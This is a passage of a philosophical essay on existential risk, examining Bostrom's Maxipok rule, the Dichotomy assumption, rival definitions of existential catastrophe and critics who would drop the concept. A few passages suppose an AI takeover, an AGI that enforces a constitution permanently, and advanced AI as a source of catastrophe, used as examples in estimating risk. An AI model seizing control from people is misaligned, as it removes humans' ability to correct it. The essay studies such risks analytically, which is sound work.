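The government lowers the expected value of the future from 99 to 95, about 4 percent, but Maxipok still leads to choosing the government, because it makes extinction less likely. If the terrorists had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the government would raise expected value from 90 to 95, and Maxipok would lead to the right choice. With a permanent loss of 5 percent, Maxipok and maximising expected value lead to different choices whenever the risk of extinction is below 5 percent.

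MacAskill and Assadi replace Bostrom's rule with the more precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in existential impact. "Near-best" might mean 90 percent of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88 percent. The claim is false if the world government and the status quo are the only options, because keeping the status quo is the best choice overall but does nothing to reduce existential risk.

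### Dichotomy

Such cases would not be a problem for Maxipok if nothing could make a good future 5 percent worse. MacAskill and Assadi use the name "Dichotomy" for the assumption that would guarantee this. According to Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or very high, and no action can move it to anywhere in between.

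Maxipok follows from Dichotomy if two further assumptions hold. People must be able to change the chance of ending up in the low group, and differences in value within each group must be tiny compared with the gap between the groups. For example, if every good future were worth between 99.5 and 100 points, the world government could lower the value of a good future by at most half a point, which is less than the extra point gained by preventing extinction.

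There are three serious arguments for Dichotomy, although it seems doubtful at first because a permanent dictator could apparently create a future of almost any value.

### Convergence on good futures

Bostrom suggested in his reply to Beckstead that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to gravity. A planet captures any object that comes close enough, and a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 percent.

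One reason to expect this concerns how people spend money as they get richer. Most of us care much more about our own comfort than about doing good, but each additional comfort adds less than the one before. The value of doing good does not decline in this way, or declines more slowly. In economists' terms, people may have utility of the form

U = f(x) + g(y),

where *x* is spending on oneself, *y* is spending on moral aims, *f* levels off and *g* is roughly a straight line. Take someone for whom *f* is the natural logarithm of *x* and *g* is *y* divided by 100,000. She spends her first 100,000 dollars on herself and everything beyond that on moral aims. With 50,000 dollars she gives nothing away, but with a billion she gives away 99.99 percent. If our descendants become that rich, even weak moral motives could determine what happens to most of their resources.

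The argument doesn't establish whether her moral aims are right. She might spend the money on building ever more temples to her god. MacAskill and Assadi add that some selfish wishes never level off either, such as a wish to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. A person's wish to be the richest alive levels off once they succeed, but if many people have this wish, their total demand for wealth has no limit.

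A dictator is even harder to fit into this picture. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments because he fears they would change his mind. *Convergence and Compromise* also argues against relying on people coming to want to promote the good, whatever it turns out to be. It rejects two arguments for optimism, one from present moral agreement and one from past moral progress, and argues that such convergence is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions.

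*Beyond Maxipok*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a more modest argument that futures fall into two groups. A great future requires many correct decisions, and humanity is very unlikely to get them all right by chance. Most great futures are therefore ones in which some process makes good decisions systematically, and such a process will get nearly everything right.

The argument is strongest if one mistake can spoil the rest. If a great future required 20 correct decisions, each a coin toss, the chance of success would be about one in a million. A process that was right 99 percent of the time would have about an 82 percent chance of success. But if each decision separately contributed 5 percent of the value, coin tosses would achieve half the value on average, and many possible futures would fall between the worst and the best. Moral philosophers have not settled which model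 is better.

### An upper limit on value

The second defence of Dichotomy is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. Imagine a hundred billion people living free and wonderfully happy lives on a restored Earth and beyond. Few of us would trade that for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. This suggests that such a society already has a good part of the value any future could have.

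MacAskill and Assadi express this idea by letting the value of an outcome be *f*(*S*), where *S* is the total well-being in it and *f* always rises but never passes a certain limit. If the limit is low enough, nearly every future in which humanity survives will come close to it, so futures will be either near zero or near the limit. But if it is so low that we are already close to it, we would lose little value by going extinct. So the limit has to lie in a fairly narrow range, low enough that nearly every future in which we survive comes close to it, but high enough that we are not close to it already.

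They also object that on this view, the value of our actions depends on how well ancient Egyptians and distant aliens fared. Worse for Dichotomy, a large enough population elsewhere makes the limit almost irrelevant to our choices. Let

*f*(*S*) = *S* / (*S* + 100),

which can never exceed 1. In an otherwise empty universe, a second 100 units of well-being add only a third as much value as the first 100. If aliens already enjoy 100,000 units, the second 100 add 99.8 percent as much as the first. Doubling the size of a good future then nearly doubles the difference humanity makes, just as it would without a limit.

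Limits on badness are less plausible. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future that fills the solar system with beings in excruciating pain, and a technology that would either end it painlessly or make it ten times larger. If ten times as many victims makes it ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 percent. (The paper puts the threshold at below 10 percent, apparently having swapped the two outcomes.)

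If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, futures can differ enormously in how bad they are, and Dichotomy fails. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, so the worst possible future might be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. If so, a chance of that future greater than one in 10²² would make the expected value of survival negative, and it could be best to promote extinction. Someone could avoid this by limiting badness too, but would then have to say that beyond some point, doubling the number of victims makes a future almost no worse.

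### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

Dichotomy could also be true because a few uses of resources are vastly better than all others. MacAskill and Assadi call the best possible use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that used its resources for anything else would then achieve almost nothing compared with one that used the same resources to fill the cosmos with valorium. In their precise version of this claim, good uses well short of the best produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as uses close to the best.

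The relevant comparison is between the best use of matter and the uses that future people are likely to choose. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that alone does not show that people will choose worthless ones. Almost no possible arrangements are working cars, yet General Motors makes cars because it is trying to.

Some evidence suggests that experiences differ greatly in intensity. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. Taken literally, and assuming the bliss lasted five seconds, this trade implies that it was about 60 million times as good per second as ordinary life. In a survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences, more than half rated the top one at least twice as intense as the next. Twice is far less than a thousand times, but the survey compared only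 experiences that were already among the most intense in a person's life.

On the other hand, the perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the perceived strength. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings follow a similar pattern. This need not contradict Dostoevsky, because eating more ice cream may soon add little pleasure, while holding one's newborn child is many times better than any amount of it.

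MacAskill and Assadi also test the idea with a choice. One option is ten years as good as the best experiences of your life. The other is a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times better than anything you have known, the gamble would have the higher expected value. Most readers will probably prefer the guarantee, but this may show only that they dislike risk or cannot imagine how good the best possible experience would be. We did not evolve to be happy, and other minds might be capable of far more happiness than ours.

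The authors are reasonable to be undecided about this argument. It is the best of the three defences because it could be true even if future people disagreed about morality.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

MacAskill and Assadi argue that even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space. If people who want to produce it control 30 percent of the resources and everyone else produces little of value, the future will achieve about 30 percent of the value it could. Helping them gain another 1 percent of the resources would make the future slightly better without preventing any catastrophe.

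*Beyond Maxipok* says such mixed futures are possible but argues that trade makes them less likely. For example, people who care only about their home star might sell their claims to distant galaxies to those who would put them to better use. This would help if the buyers had good values, but the buyers might instead be the galaxy collectors.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that hosts the paper's summary, argued that dividing space among very many groups could support Dichotomy. The differences between groups would average out, so nearly all futures without early extinction would have about the same value. This is a good point about chance variation, but a change that affects all the groups, such as a law passed before settlement begins, would still move the average, and Dichotomy requires that nothing can do that.

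The paper's other general argument is from uncertainty. Suppose we give equal weight to two views. On the first, the future will be worth either 0 or 100. On the second, every value in between is equally likely. The chance of a future worth between 10 and 90 is then 40 percent, so Dichotomy no longer describes our expectations well.

We can apply this to the world government. If Dichotomy is true, creating the government gains 1 point by preventing extinction and loses none. If Dichotomy is false, creating it loses 4 points overall. We should therefore create it only if we are more than 80 percent confident in Dichotomy.

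This assumes that good futures are worth the same on both views. If they were worth ten times as much when Dichotomy is true, the gain in that case would be 10 points, and a confidence of about 29 percent would be enough. MacAskill and Assadi find that this reply fails for the defence based on limited value, since a limit gives no reason to think the best futures are better. It may work for valorium, depending on how one compares value between moral theories, which philosophers have not agreed on.

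One objection to this reply is that the same reasoning always lets the most extreme theory dominate, because the claimed stakes can grow faster than the probabilities shrink. If we give a 10 percent probability to the view that the best use is 1,000 times better than ordinary ones, 1 percent to 100,000 times, and 0.1 percent to 10 billion times, these views contribute 100, 1,000, and 10 million to the expected value. This is a good reason to distrust the reply, though it leaves open how people should act when theories disagree about the stakes.

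### Whether other effects wash out

Another possible argument for Maxipok is that if the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade within a few thousand years, only an existential catastrophe can affect most of the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that this would support a different rule, to maximise the chance that the civilisation humans began survives. Permanent tyranny also counts as an existential catastrophe, but anyone who thinks that every dictatorship eventually fades has no particular reason to worry about it.

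MacAskill and Assadi also deny that the effects of everything else fade. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and describe two ways it might happen. First, a government could give the task of enforcing a constitution to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The AGI could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not changed. Second, whoever first settled a star system could keep it indefinitely if distance and protective clouds of dust made it easy to defend, even against a much stronger attacker.

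Events that seem temporary could then have permanent effects. A dictator whose hold on power was secure for only ten years might use those years to secure it for another twenty, and develop AGI within that time.

These mechanisms are plausible, but neither has ever operated, so the estimate that lock-in is as likely as extinction is a judgement rather than a measurement, as are many estimates of existential risk. It is also hard to know which lasting changes to aim for. *Beyond Maxipok* suggests that people can rarely foresee the effects of their actions more than a thousand years ahead, except where a state of the world is very stable. It also expresses doubt that most lasting changes short of catastrophe should be high priorities, because many of them would prevent later generations from reconsidering. This counts against trying to lock in particular values now, but not against delaying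 such decisions, which MacAskill and Assadi recommend.

### Replies on the EA Forum

Cotton-Barratt makes four objections to the argument in his forum comments (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). The first is to the phrase "if Maxipok is false". He says a heuristic is a rule that gives good answers often enough to be useful, so it cannot be true or false. He would judge it by how often it succeeds compared with other rules people might adopt.

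This is correct, and it weakens the world government case, because a single counterexample refutes a universal principle but not a rule of thumb. Yet the claim that people should usually follow Maxipok can still be false. Cotton-Barratt recognises this by distinguishing the heuristic from what he calls strong Maxipok, the view that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should adopt Maxipok as a guiding principle. The paper's arguments bear on that view.

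He also objects that the paper attacks a stronger claim than Bostrom made. He says that even when he generally accepted Maxipok, he might not have accepted the paper's precise version, and he guesses that Bostrom would not have accepted such a strong form of Dichotomy. He minds this less in the paper, which openly substitutes its own version, than in the forum summary. Bostrom's words "at best" and "rule of thumb" support this objection. But Bostrom also wrote that reducing existential risk should be a "dominant consideration" in impersonal action, and many readers have taken that literally. The paper therefore argues against a view that people do hold, though refuting it would not refute everything Bostrom said.

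Cotton-Barratt's third objection is that a weaker form of Dichotomy may be enough. He suspects most lock-ins that move us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. Most harmful lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes, and anyone following Maxipok would already try to avoid them. He allows for exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

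The world government shows why this matters. MacAskill and Assadi stipulate that it would certainly make the future 5 percent worse. A real government would be more of a gamble. It might do little lasting harm or it might become a tyranny, and the 5 percent could be an average of these possibilities. The table compares having no world government with three possible governments, each of which would eliminate the 1 percent risk from bioterrorism:

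| What the government does to the future | Chance of existential catastrophe | Expected value | Does Maxipok favour it? | Does expected value favour it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No government is created | 1% | 99 | – | – |
| A certain loss of 5 percent | 0% | 95 | Yes | No |
| A 5 percent chance of losing everything | 5% | 95 | No | No |
| A certain loss of half a percent | 0% | 99.5 | Yes | Yes |

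Maxipok is bad advice only when the loss is moderate and fairly certain. If Cotton-Barratt is right about lock-ins, such cases are uncommon. However, he offers his weaker Dichotomy as an intuition, and it faces much the same difficulties as the strong form. Defending it requires a reason to think that futures short of the best usually fall very far short, and the most obvious candidate is valorium.

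His last objection is that showing better actions exist does not tell anyone how to find them. Before giving up Maxipok, he would want practical guidance and an argument that following that guidance would do better in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi propose that people work on "grand challenges", events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. But it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether a treaty on space resources would change the value of the future by 0.1 percent or 0.001 percent.

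This is the most damaging reply to their practical proposal. Maxipok has a similar problem, since nobody can measure how much a given project reduces existential risk, but people at least know that a world without engineered pandemics is safer. Another commenter noted that rival powers might agree not to destroy the world but be unable to agree on which values to make permanent. Only the proposals that keep decisions open, such as treaties that expire, avoid this difficulty. Someone who follows Maxipok also has most reason to support these proposals, because a hasty and irreversible decision might be an existential catastrophe.

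There can be reason to look beyond Maxipok even if Dichotomy is true. *Beyond Maxipok* roughly accepts that futures fall into two groups, but still recommends a second aim alongside avoiding catastrophe: making it more likely that humanity comes under what it calls good reflective governance. This is a way of making decisions that is good enough to correct its own mistakes. A safe world without such governance might never achieve much. If that failure were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, but people who look only for threats to prevent could easily overlook it.

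### The concept without the rule

None of the definitions becomes false if Maxipok is wrong. Bostrom himself says that an existential catastrophe is not by definition bad all things considered, so the definition cannot imply that preventing one comes before everything else.

MacAskill and Assadi use Bostrom's definition word for word, and they say that reducing existential risk remains important. They also need the concept to state their objection, because their formula separates the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from the value of the future if humanity avoids it. Nobody could calculate either without deciding what counts as an existential catastrophe. In the world government case, extinction is still the worst thing that could happen, and a government that could prevent it without sacrificing anything else should do so.

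The objection does show that the concept is less useful for some purposes, as Bostrom's remark about two groups of futures implied. If most futures were either excellent or nearly worthless, a government could learn most of what it needed to know from the chance of existential catastrophe. But if futures vary continuously in value, two policies can carry the same existential risk and still differ greatly in how good a future they lead to. MacAskill and Assadi therefore want people to widen their concern from existential risk to every kind of lock-in, as Bostrom once widened it from extinction to existential risk.

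In a forum comment, MacAskill also objects to the term "existential risk" itself, saying that it is easily confused with extinction risk and blurs together two quite different ways of affecting the future. This is a reason to report the chance of extinction separately from the chance that people survive into a ruined future. Doing so requires no change to the definition.

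## When an objection to one definition counts against the concept

Rejecting Maxipok does not affect the definitions of existential risk, but many critics object to the definitions and conclude that the concept is faulty. They usually give too little support for that conclusion. According to an old story, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes brought a plucked chicken to Plato's school in response. This counterexample showed that the definition was wrong, but nobody concluded that the concept of a human being was useless.

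### The missing premise

Set out in steps, the argument against the concept goes like this:

1. A definition of existential catastrophe gives the wrong verdict on some case.
2. The definition is therefore inadequate.
3. People should therefore give up the concept.

A definition is inadequate if it misclassifies a case that could realistically happen and that it must classify correctly to serve its purpose. But this alone is not a reason to give up the concept, because there may be a better definition. To reject the concept, a critic must also show either that every acceptable definition has the same fault or that other concepts serve the same purpose better.

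An objection to one definition sometimes counts against the concept itself, either because no rewording can avoid the objection or because a different concept works better. No rewording makes "the largest whole number" coherent, because adding 1 to any whole number gives a larger one. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things released. They gave it up when oxygen explained the same observations better, including why metals gain weight when they burn.

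A fault shared by every definition counts against the concept only if people could avoid the fault by doing without the concept. Greaves notes that the puzzles about which probabilities to use, and about what it means to "bring about" a loss, are not specific to existential catastrophe. They would also arise for an ordinary catastrophe, such as a flood, if one defined it by lost expected value.

### Three tests

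One can therefore ask three questions about any objection to a definition:

- Does the fault recur in rival definitions?
- Can one repair it without an ad hoc clause?
- Is there still a use for the concept?

An ad hoc clause is one whose only purpose is to avoid a counterexample. The word "premature" is not ad hoc, because people who want to prevent extinction have no use for a definition that includes an unpreventable end billions of years from now. An exception for "minds copied from religious extremists" would be ad hoc, because it would deal with Torres's uploaded fanatics but not with fanatical robots that did the same thing.

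A clause is probably ad hoc if it separates cases that matter for the same reason. Greaves mentions that a definition could require an existential catastrophe to come from a certain source, such as badly managed new technology. This would focus attention on the dangers that worry many researchers most, but it would exclude an asteroid that killed everyone, even though the loss would be just as great.

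For five common objections, the tests give these results:

| Objection | Does the fault recur in rival definitions? | Can one repair it without an ad hoc clause? | Is there still a use for the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species: if humans evolve into a wiser species, humanity counts as extinct | Only in definitions tied to *Homo sapiens*, though every definition must settle whose future counts | Yes, by referring to intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth | Yes |
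| All-or-nothing potential: a tyranny with a 1 percent chance of ending leaves our potential intact | Only on the best-case reading of "potential" | Yes, by taking account of how likely each future is | Yes |
| Technological maturity: a just society that lasts a billion years counts as a catastrophe | Only in Bostrom's classification; elsewhere the result depends on the user's values | Yes, by dropping maturity as the standard | Yes |
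| Contested values: people with different values disagree about what counts | Yes, and to some extent even in definitions by extinction | Partly, by stating the values or by counting only what nearly everyone would find terrible | Yes, for people who think much of what matters lies in the future |
| Vagueness: nobody can say exactly how large a loss must be | Yes, though definitions by extinction have few borderline cases | Yes, by choosing a threshold for the task | Yes, unless most realistic cases are borderline |

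None of these objections supplies the missing premise by itself. The objection about contested values comes closest, because it applies at least partly to every definition. Arepo imagines everyone coming to believe that creating additional happy people has no value. Humanity might then stay on Earth, and someone who thinks a larger happy population is always better would have to call the spread of this belief an existential catastrophe. Arepo strongly favours adding up well-being in this way, but still finds it "needlessly biasing" for the terminology to have this result.

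A concept can depend on values and still be useful. Doctors disagree about whether certain conditions are illnesses, partly because they disagree about what a good life requires, but hospitals still need the concept of illness. Authors who define existential risk can at least say whose values they are using, as *Democratising Risk* asks them to.

A more ambitious critic could combine the objections and argue that every definition may have some fault, even if no single fault affects them all. Definitions based on extinction leave out tyranny, definitions based on lost value depend on contested values, and lists of outcomes need arbitrary thresholds.

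This is probably true, but it is also true of poverty. The alternatives to an income line have faults too. A list of necessities goes out of date, and asking people whether they feel poor gives different answers in different countries. Governments can use several measures and say which one they are using. Greaves similarly thinks people can reasonably prefer different definitions of existential catastrophe, and that the main thing is to be clear about which one they are using.

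### When vagueness makes a concept useless

A concept is vague if it has borderline cases, in which even someone who knows all the facts can't say whether it applies. Nobody can name the exact day on which a child becomes an adult, but a six-year-old clearly isn't one and a forty-year-old clearly is. A legislature can draw an exact line where a decision needs one, as it does for voting. Premature extinction is likewise clearly an existential catastrophe, and an ordinary recession clearly isn't, whatever one thinks about an event that destroys half of humanity's expected value.

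Vagueness becomes a serious problem when most of the cases that matter are near the threshold. Suppose a government lists 20 dangers. If 18 would destroy either more than 95 percent of humanity's expected value or less than 5 percent, experts who disagree about the threshold will usually disagree about how to classify two dangers at most. But if 15 of the 20 would destroy between 30 and 80 percent, the threshold will largely determine which dangers count as existential. The government would then learn more from the estimated losses than from the classification, as Bostrom's remark about the limits of the concept implies.

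When a threshold is vague, authors can also shift it without noticing. An author might count any loss above 50 percent when estimating how likely an existential catastrophe is, but assume a loss of 99 percent when describing how bad it would be. The danger will then look worse than it would if the author used either threshold throughout.

People also use "vague" for words that have several distinct meanings. Arepo finds that writers use "recovery" from a collapse to mean regaining industry, modern technology, or a space programme that could settle other planets. Suppose the chances of regaining these after a war are 90, 70 and 20 percent. "Humanity would probably recover" is true if it refers to industry or modern technology, but false if it refers to the space programme. A writer has to choose a meaning before an exact threshold can help.

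Exact thresholds can also cause problems. Bostrom and Ćirković count 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage as enough for a global catastrophe. When Arepo wrote in 2022, COVID-19 had caused about 6 million confirmed deaths, probably more than 20 million actual deaths, and over 10 trillion dollars of losses. It had passed the threshold, but he was unsure whether longtermists generally treated it as a global catastrophe.

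He adds that the world economy was about 2.5 times as large as it had been twenty years earlier. A loss of 10 trillion dollars around the year 2000 would therefore have been about 2.5 times as large a share of the world economy at the time. A fixed sum is exact, but it represents less and less harm as the world grows richer. Greaves's "large fraction" is vaguer but avoids this problem.

Some cases look borderline because the evidence is inconclusive, even when the definition is precise. Greaves notes that there may be no definite answer to whether an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe if the evidence supports more than one reasonable set of probabilities. Suppose the future was worth 100 before the takeover, and will be worth 100 if people regain control and 0 if they don't. If the chance of regaining control could reasonably be put anywhere between 5 and 60 percent, the expected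 loss is anywhere between 40 and 95 percent. A threshold of 50 percent is exact, but it doesn't settle whether this takeover counts, because the loss could reasonably be put above or below it. More research might settle the question, but a better definition would not.

### The objection to the label

Arepo finds "existential" an odd word for a catastrophe that leaves humanity in existence. A stricter version of this objection, based on the word's root, is that a risk is existential only if it bears directly on humanity's survival, and that using the word for lesser risks weakens its meaning.

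One way to tell whether an objection concerns the label is to imagine changing the label. If everyone agreed to say "category A disaster" for extinction or anything about as bad for the whole future, the complaint about existence would disappear, but people would still have to decide which events belong in category A and how to prevent them. Greaves therefore answers that the complaint justifies at most a new name. She keeps the old one for continuity with existing discussions.

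The worry about weakening the word "existential" is fair when people apply it to ordinary threats to online privacy. But the broader definitions exclude these threats, since losing some privacy on social media would not destroy most of the future's value. The right response is to apply the definitions carefully. A permanent worldwide tyranny is not a lesser risk in the relevant sense, even though people would survive it.

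Arepo makes another point that would still apply if the concept were renamed. He thinks we should treat how many people will live and how well they will live as separate questions. This is good advice for making estimates, but a government may still have to compare the two kinds of danger. Suppose it can afford only one of two programmes, one that would lower the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point and another that would lower the chance of permanent tyranny by 3. The broad concept does not settle the choice, but it includes both dangers, so a government looking for the worst threats to the future does not overlook tyranny.

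### Schuster and Woods's rejection of the concept

In *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) reject much more than the label. They complain that researchers on existential risk never discuss what "existential" means, although the word has a long history in philosophy. Existentialists such as Søren Kierkegaard and Simone de Beauvoir started from people's experience of having bodies, facing death and not being sure that anything they care about will last. Schuster and Woods think people find meaning and learn to care for one another in this insecure condition, which Bostrom treats as a problem for technology to solve. They conclude that for him, the greatest existential risk is "to remain existential".

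This argument partly depends on two meanings of the word "existential." When Bostrom calls a risk existential, he means that it threatens humanity's existence or future, and he could have chosen another term. But Schuster and Woods also claim, roughly, that a future without vulnerability would lack something essential to a good life, and this claim about value does not depend on the word.

Someone who accepts this claim can still define existential catastrophe by lost expected value, but will classify some events differently from Bostrom. Suppose a future of mortal people who depend on one another is worth 100, and a future in which superintelligent machines have removed every danger is worth 10. An irreversible move from the first to the second would destroy 90 percent of the value. Schuster and Woods come close to saying this when they warn of the risk of "irrevocably changing" the planet's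 existential structures.

Schuster and Woods also draw on Hans Jonas, a student of Martin Heidegger who wrote about ethics in an age of nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. Jonas denied that people have a duty to create a utopia or end all suffering, but he held that they must not endanger the indefinite continuation of humanity on Earth. Schuster and Woods take his argument to forbid permanent decisions that would deprive later generations of the human condition. These principles rule out causing extinction and some kinds of lock-in, so anyone following them would need a concept very like existential risk. Jonas disagrees with Bostrom mainly about whether people should also aim for a far better future.

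Many of their other objections apply only to particular definitions. Their book's criticism of technological maturity, for example, does not affect definitions that leave maturity out. Woods said on The Good Robot podcast, in the episode *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, that the book concentrates on an early model of existential risk and that the field was changing fast. Schuster and Woods also object that researchers who want to prevent every extinction seem to ignore the one that will come when the universe runs down. The word "premature" in Bostrom's 2013 definition already deals with this.

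A more promising suggestion is that political thinking might do better with a timescale such as 100,000 years than with the whole future. If 10 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, that period would contain

1,000 × 10 billion = 10 trillion lives.

If a definition of existential risk counted only lives in the next 100,000 years, extinction today would still prevent nearly all of them. A tyranny that lasted all 100,000 years would count as permanent, even if people escaped from it later. The shorter timescale would greatly reduce the amount at stake and change some verdicts, but people who adopted it would still need a word for disasters that destroy most of the future they care about.

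The charge that the concept belittles historical atrocities is more serious. Woods told The Good Robot that the original model does not count past genocides as existential, and that people often discuss them dismissively. Bostrom invites this criticism when he calls a disaster from which humanity could recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* points out that in the next sentence he suggests viewing both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. A definition does not imply that the events it leaves out are unimportant, just as the legal definition of murder does not imply that torture is unimportant. But people can use a harmless definition callously, and it is fair to criticise Bostrom's phrase.

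One could also apply the concept to smaller groups. A genocide that leaves no survivors ends a people's future as completely as extinction would end humanity's, so it would be natural to call it an existential catastrophe for that people. Using the concept this way would answer part of the complaint.

Schuster and Woods recommend an ethics of care and cooperation among people and other species, which they call existential ecology, instead of the usual approach. It may well make the world safer, and unlike the standard definitions, it draws attention to who bears a risk and whether they agreed to it. But they admit that existential thought alone will not stop catastrophes. A government also can't use an ethics of care to determine whether a new virus threatens the whole future or only the next few years. Existential ecology serves a different purpose from the concept of existential risk, so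 it can't replace that concept.

### Whether talk of existential risk does harm

A well-defined concept might still deserve to be abandoned because using it does harm. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct one such objection, which they call the Distraction Argument. According to this argument, talk of AI's existential risks increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, and so distracts people from the harm AI already does. Redefining existential risk would not answer this objection, because the objection is to the effects of discussing such risk.

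Whether the objection is right depends on evidence about those effects. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings of catastrophe caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worries, and that more investment could support work on present harms as well as future ones. If better evidence did show a distraction, that would be a reason to change how much people talk about existential risk, and perhaps who talks about it. It would justify dropping the concept only if discussing the same dangers in other terms avoided the distraction.

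### Replacing the terms

Arepo has proposed a hierarchy of new terms to replace the existing vocabulary. The broadest is "longtermist regress", which means any noteworthy fall in the expected value of the long-term future. One kind of regress is a "contraction", a fall in the expected number of people. Another is a fall in their average well-being.

He then divides contractions by whether they set humanity back past a "milestone", an achievement that seems essential to reaching an astronomically large population. A war that left nobody able to make most industrial technology would be a milestone contraction, while a financial crisis that slowed progress for a few years would be a sub-milestone one.

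The new terms work well for calculating expected value, because nobody has to decide whether a loss is drastic or permanent before counting it. They also make small but likely losses harder to overlook. For example, a 50 percent chance of a setback that would lower the value of the future by 1 percent is an expected loss of 0.5 percent, which is larger than the 0.4 percent expected loss from a 0.4 percent chance of a disaster that would destroy everything.

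However, dividing losses into fewer people and lower average well-being does not cover every case. A commenter on the proposal imagined a future that is certain to contain 3 units of population, each with a well-being of 3, for a total of 9. An event then replaces it with a coin toss:

| | Population | Average well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| After it, if the coin lands heads | 7 | 1 | 7 |
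| After it, if the coin lands tails | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Expected value after it | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The expected population and the expected average well-being have both risen, but the expected total has fallen. The event is therefore a regress but neither a contraction nor a fall in average well-being. Arepo accepted the point and reclassified the two categories as rules of thumb.

Arepo's terms also share some faults with the ones they replace. "Noteworthy" and "noticeable" are at least as vague as "large fraction", and people disagree about what well-being is. Another commenter thought the hierarchy presupposed total utilitarianism. Arepo replied that the terms could refer to average value instead of average well-being, which would make them more neutral but closer to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition.

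Extinction and permanent tyranny are also in different parts of the hierarchy. Arepo classifies a stable tyranny that spreads through the universe as technological progress combined with a fall in average well-being, and he notes that it could be much better or much worse than extinction. Anyone who wanted to discuss the worst cases together would have to define a class of extremely large regresses, which would amount to existential catastrophe under another name. The new terms are therefore useful for people who build models, but they don't remove the need for the old concept.

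*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* keeps the concept of existential catastrophe but divides it into a family of outcomes. It describes each outcome in terms of biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful human agency, without combining these into a single score. The paper warns that this description alone cannot show whether a loss is irreversible, because the same damage may be temporary in one setting and permanent in another. It still groups the outcomes as existential events, so readers can discuss them separately or as a class.

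### Holding defenders to the same standard

Defenders of the concept can answer many objections by adopting a better definition, but they then have to recheck the claims they made under the old one. Suppose they put existential risk this century at 12 percent: 4 percent for extinction, 5 percent for permanent tyranny and 3 percent for contented stagnation. A critic then persuades them that contented stagnation is not a catastrophe. Their estimate should fall to 9 percent, or to 4 percent if they decide to count only extinction.

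A new definition can even reverse a recommendation. Suppose that faster technological progress would lower the chance of stagnation by 2 percentage points and raise the chance of extinction by 1. It would then reduce existential risk from 12 to 11 percent under the original definition, which counts stagnation, but increase it from 9 to 10 percent under a definition that doesn't.

A related mistake is to argue from how bad extinction would be and then rank dangers by a broader measure. The argument might run:

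1. Extinction would be one of the worst things that could happen.
2. Reducing existential risk should therefore be a top priority.
3. Advanced AI poses the greatest existential risk.
4. Work on AI safety should therefore come first.

Philosophers call this equivocation if "existential risk" changes its meaning along the way. The step from extinction to a top priority works only if the term means extinction risk. The claim about AI may be true only if the term also covers tyranny and other losses of potential. With some invented figures, the two meanings give different rankings:

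| Danger | Chance of extinction | Chance of another existential catastrophe | Total existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Advanced AI | 2% | 6% | 8% |

Pandemics rank as the top risk if only extinction counts, but AI does if every existential catastrophe counts. The argument from extinction supports only the first ranking. To put AI first, defenders need a separate argument that the other outcomes are about as bad as extinction. That argument is fairly easy to make for a permanent and brutal tyranny, but much harder for contented stagnation.

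The argument that all other effects wash out has the same gap. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this argument supports only protecting civilisation's survival.

Adopting a definition without checking how it fits with others can also cause mistakes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines existential risk as the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential. It calls this a subset of catastrophic risk, which it describes as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. A violent seizure of world power would fit both definitions. But on Ord's account, a peaceful and irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress could destroy humanity's potential without mass deaths or severe disruption. Existential risk is therefore a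 subset of catastrophic risk only if one excludes such cases or counts lost potential as a harm.

Swoboda and colleagues find that both critics and people who warn about AI often use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without clarifying whether they mean different things. Because the debate about AI mostly concerns extinction, they propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean extinction risk. This would prevent some equivocation, but people would need another name for the broader concept. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids the problem by using "existential AI risk" for permanent and drastic losses of potential, and "AI extinction risk" for biological extinction alone.

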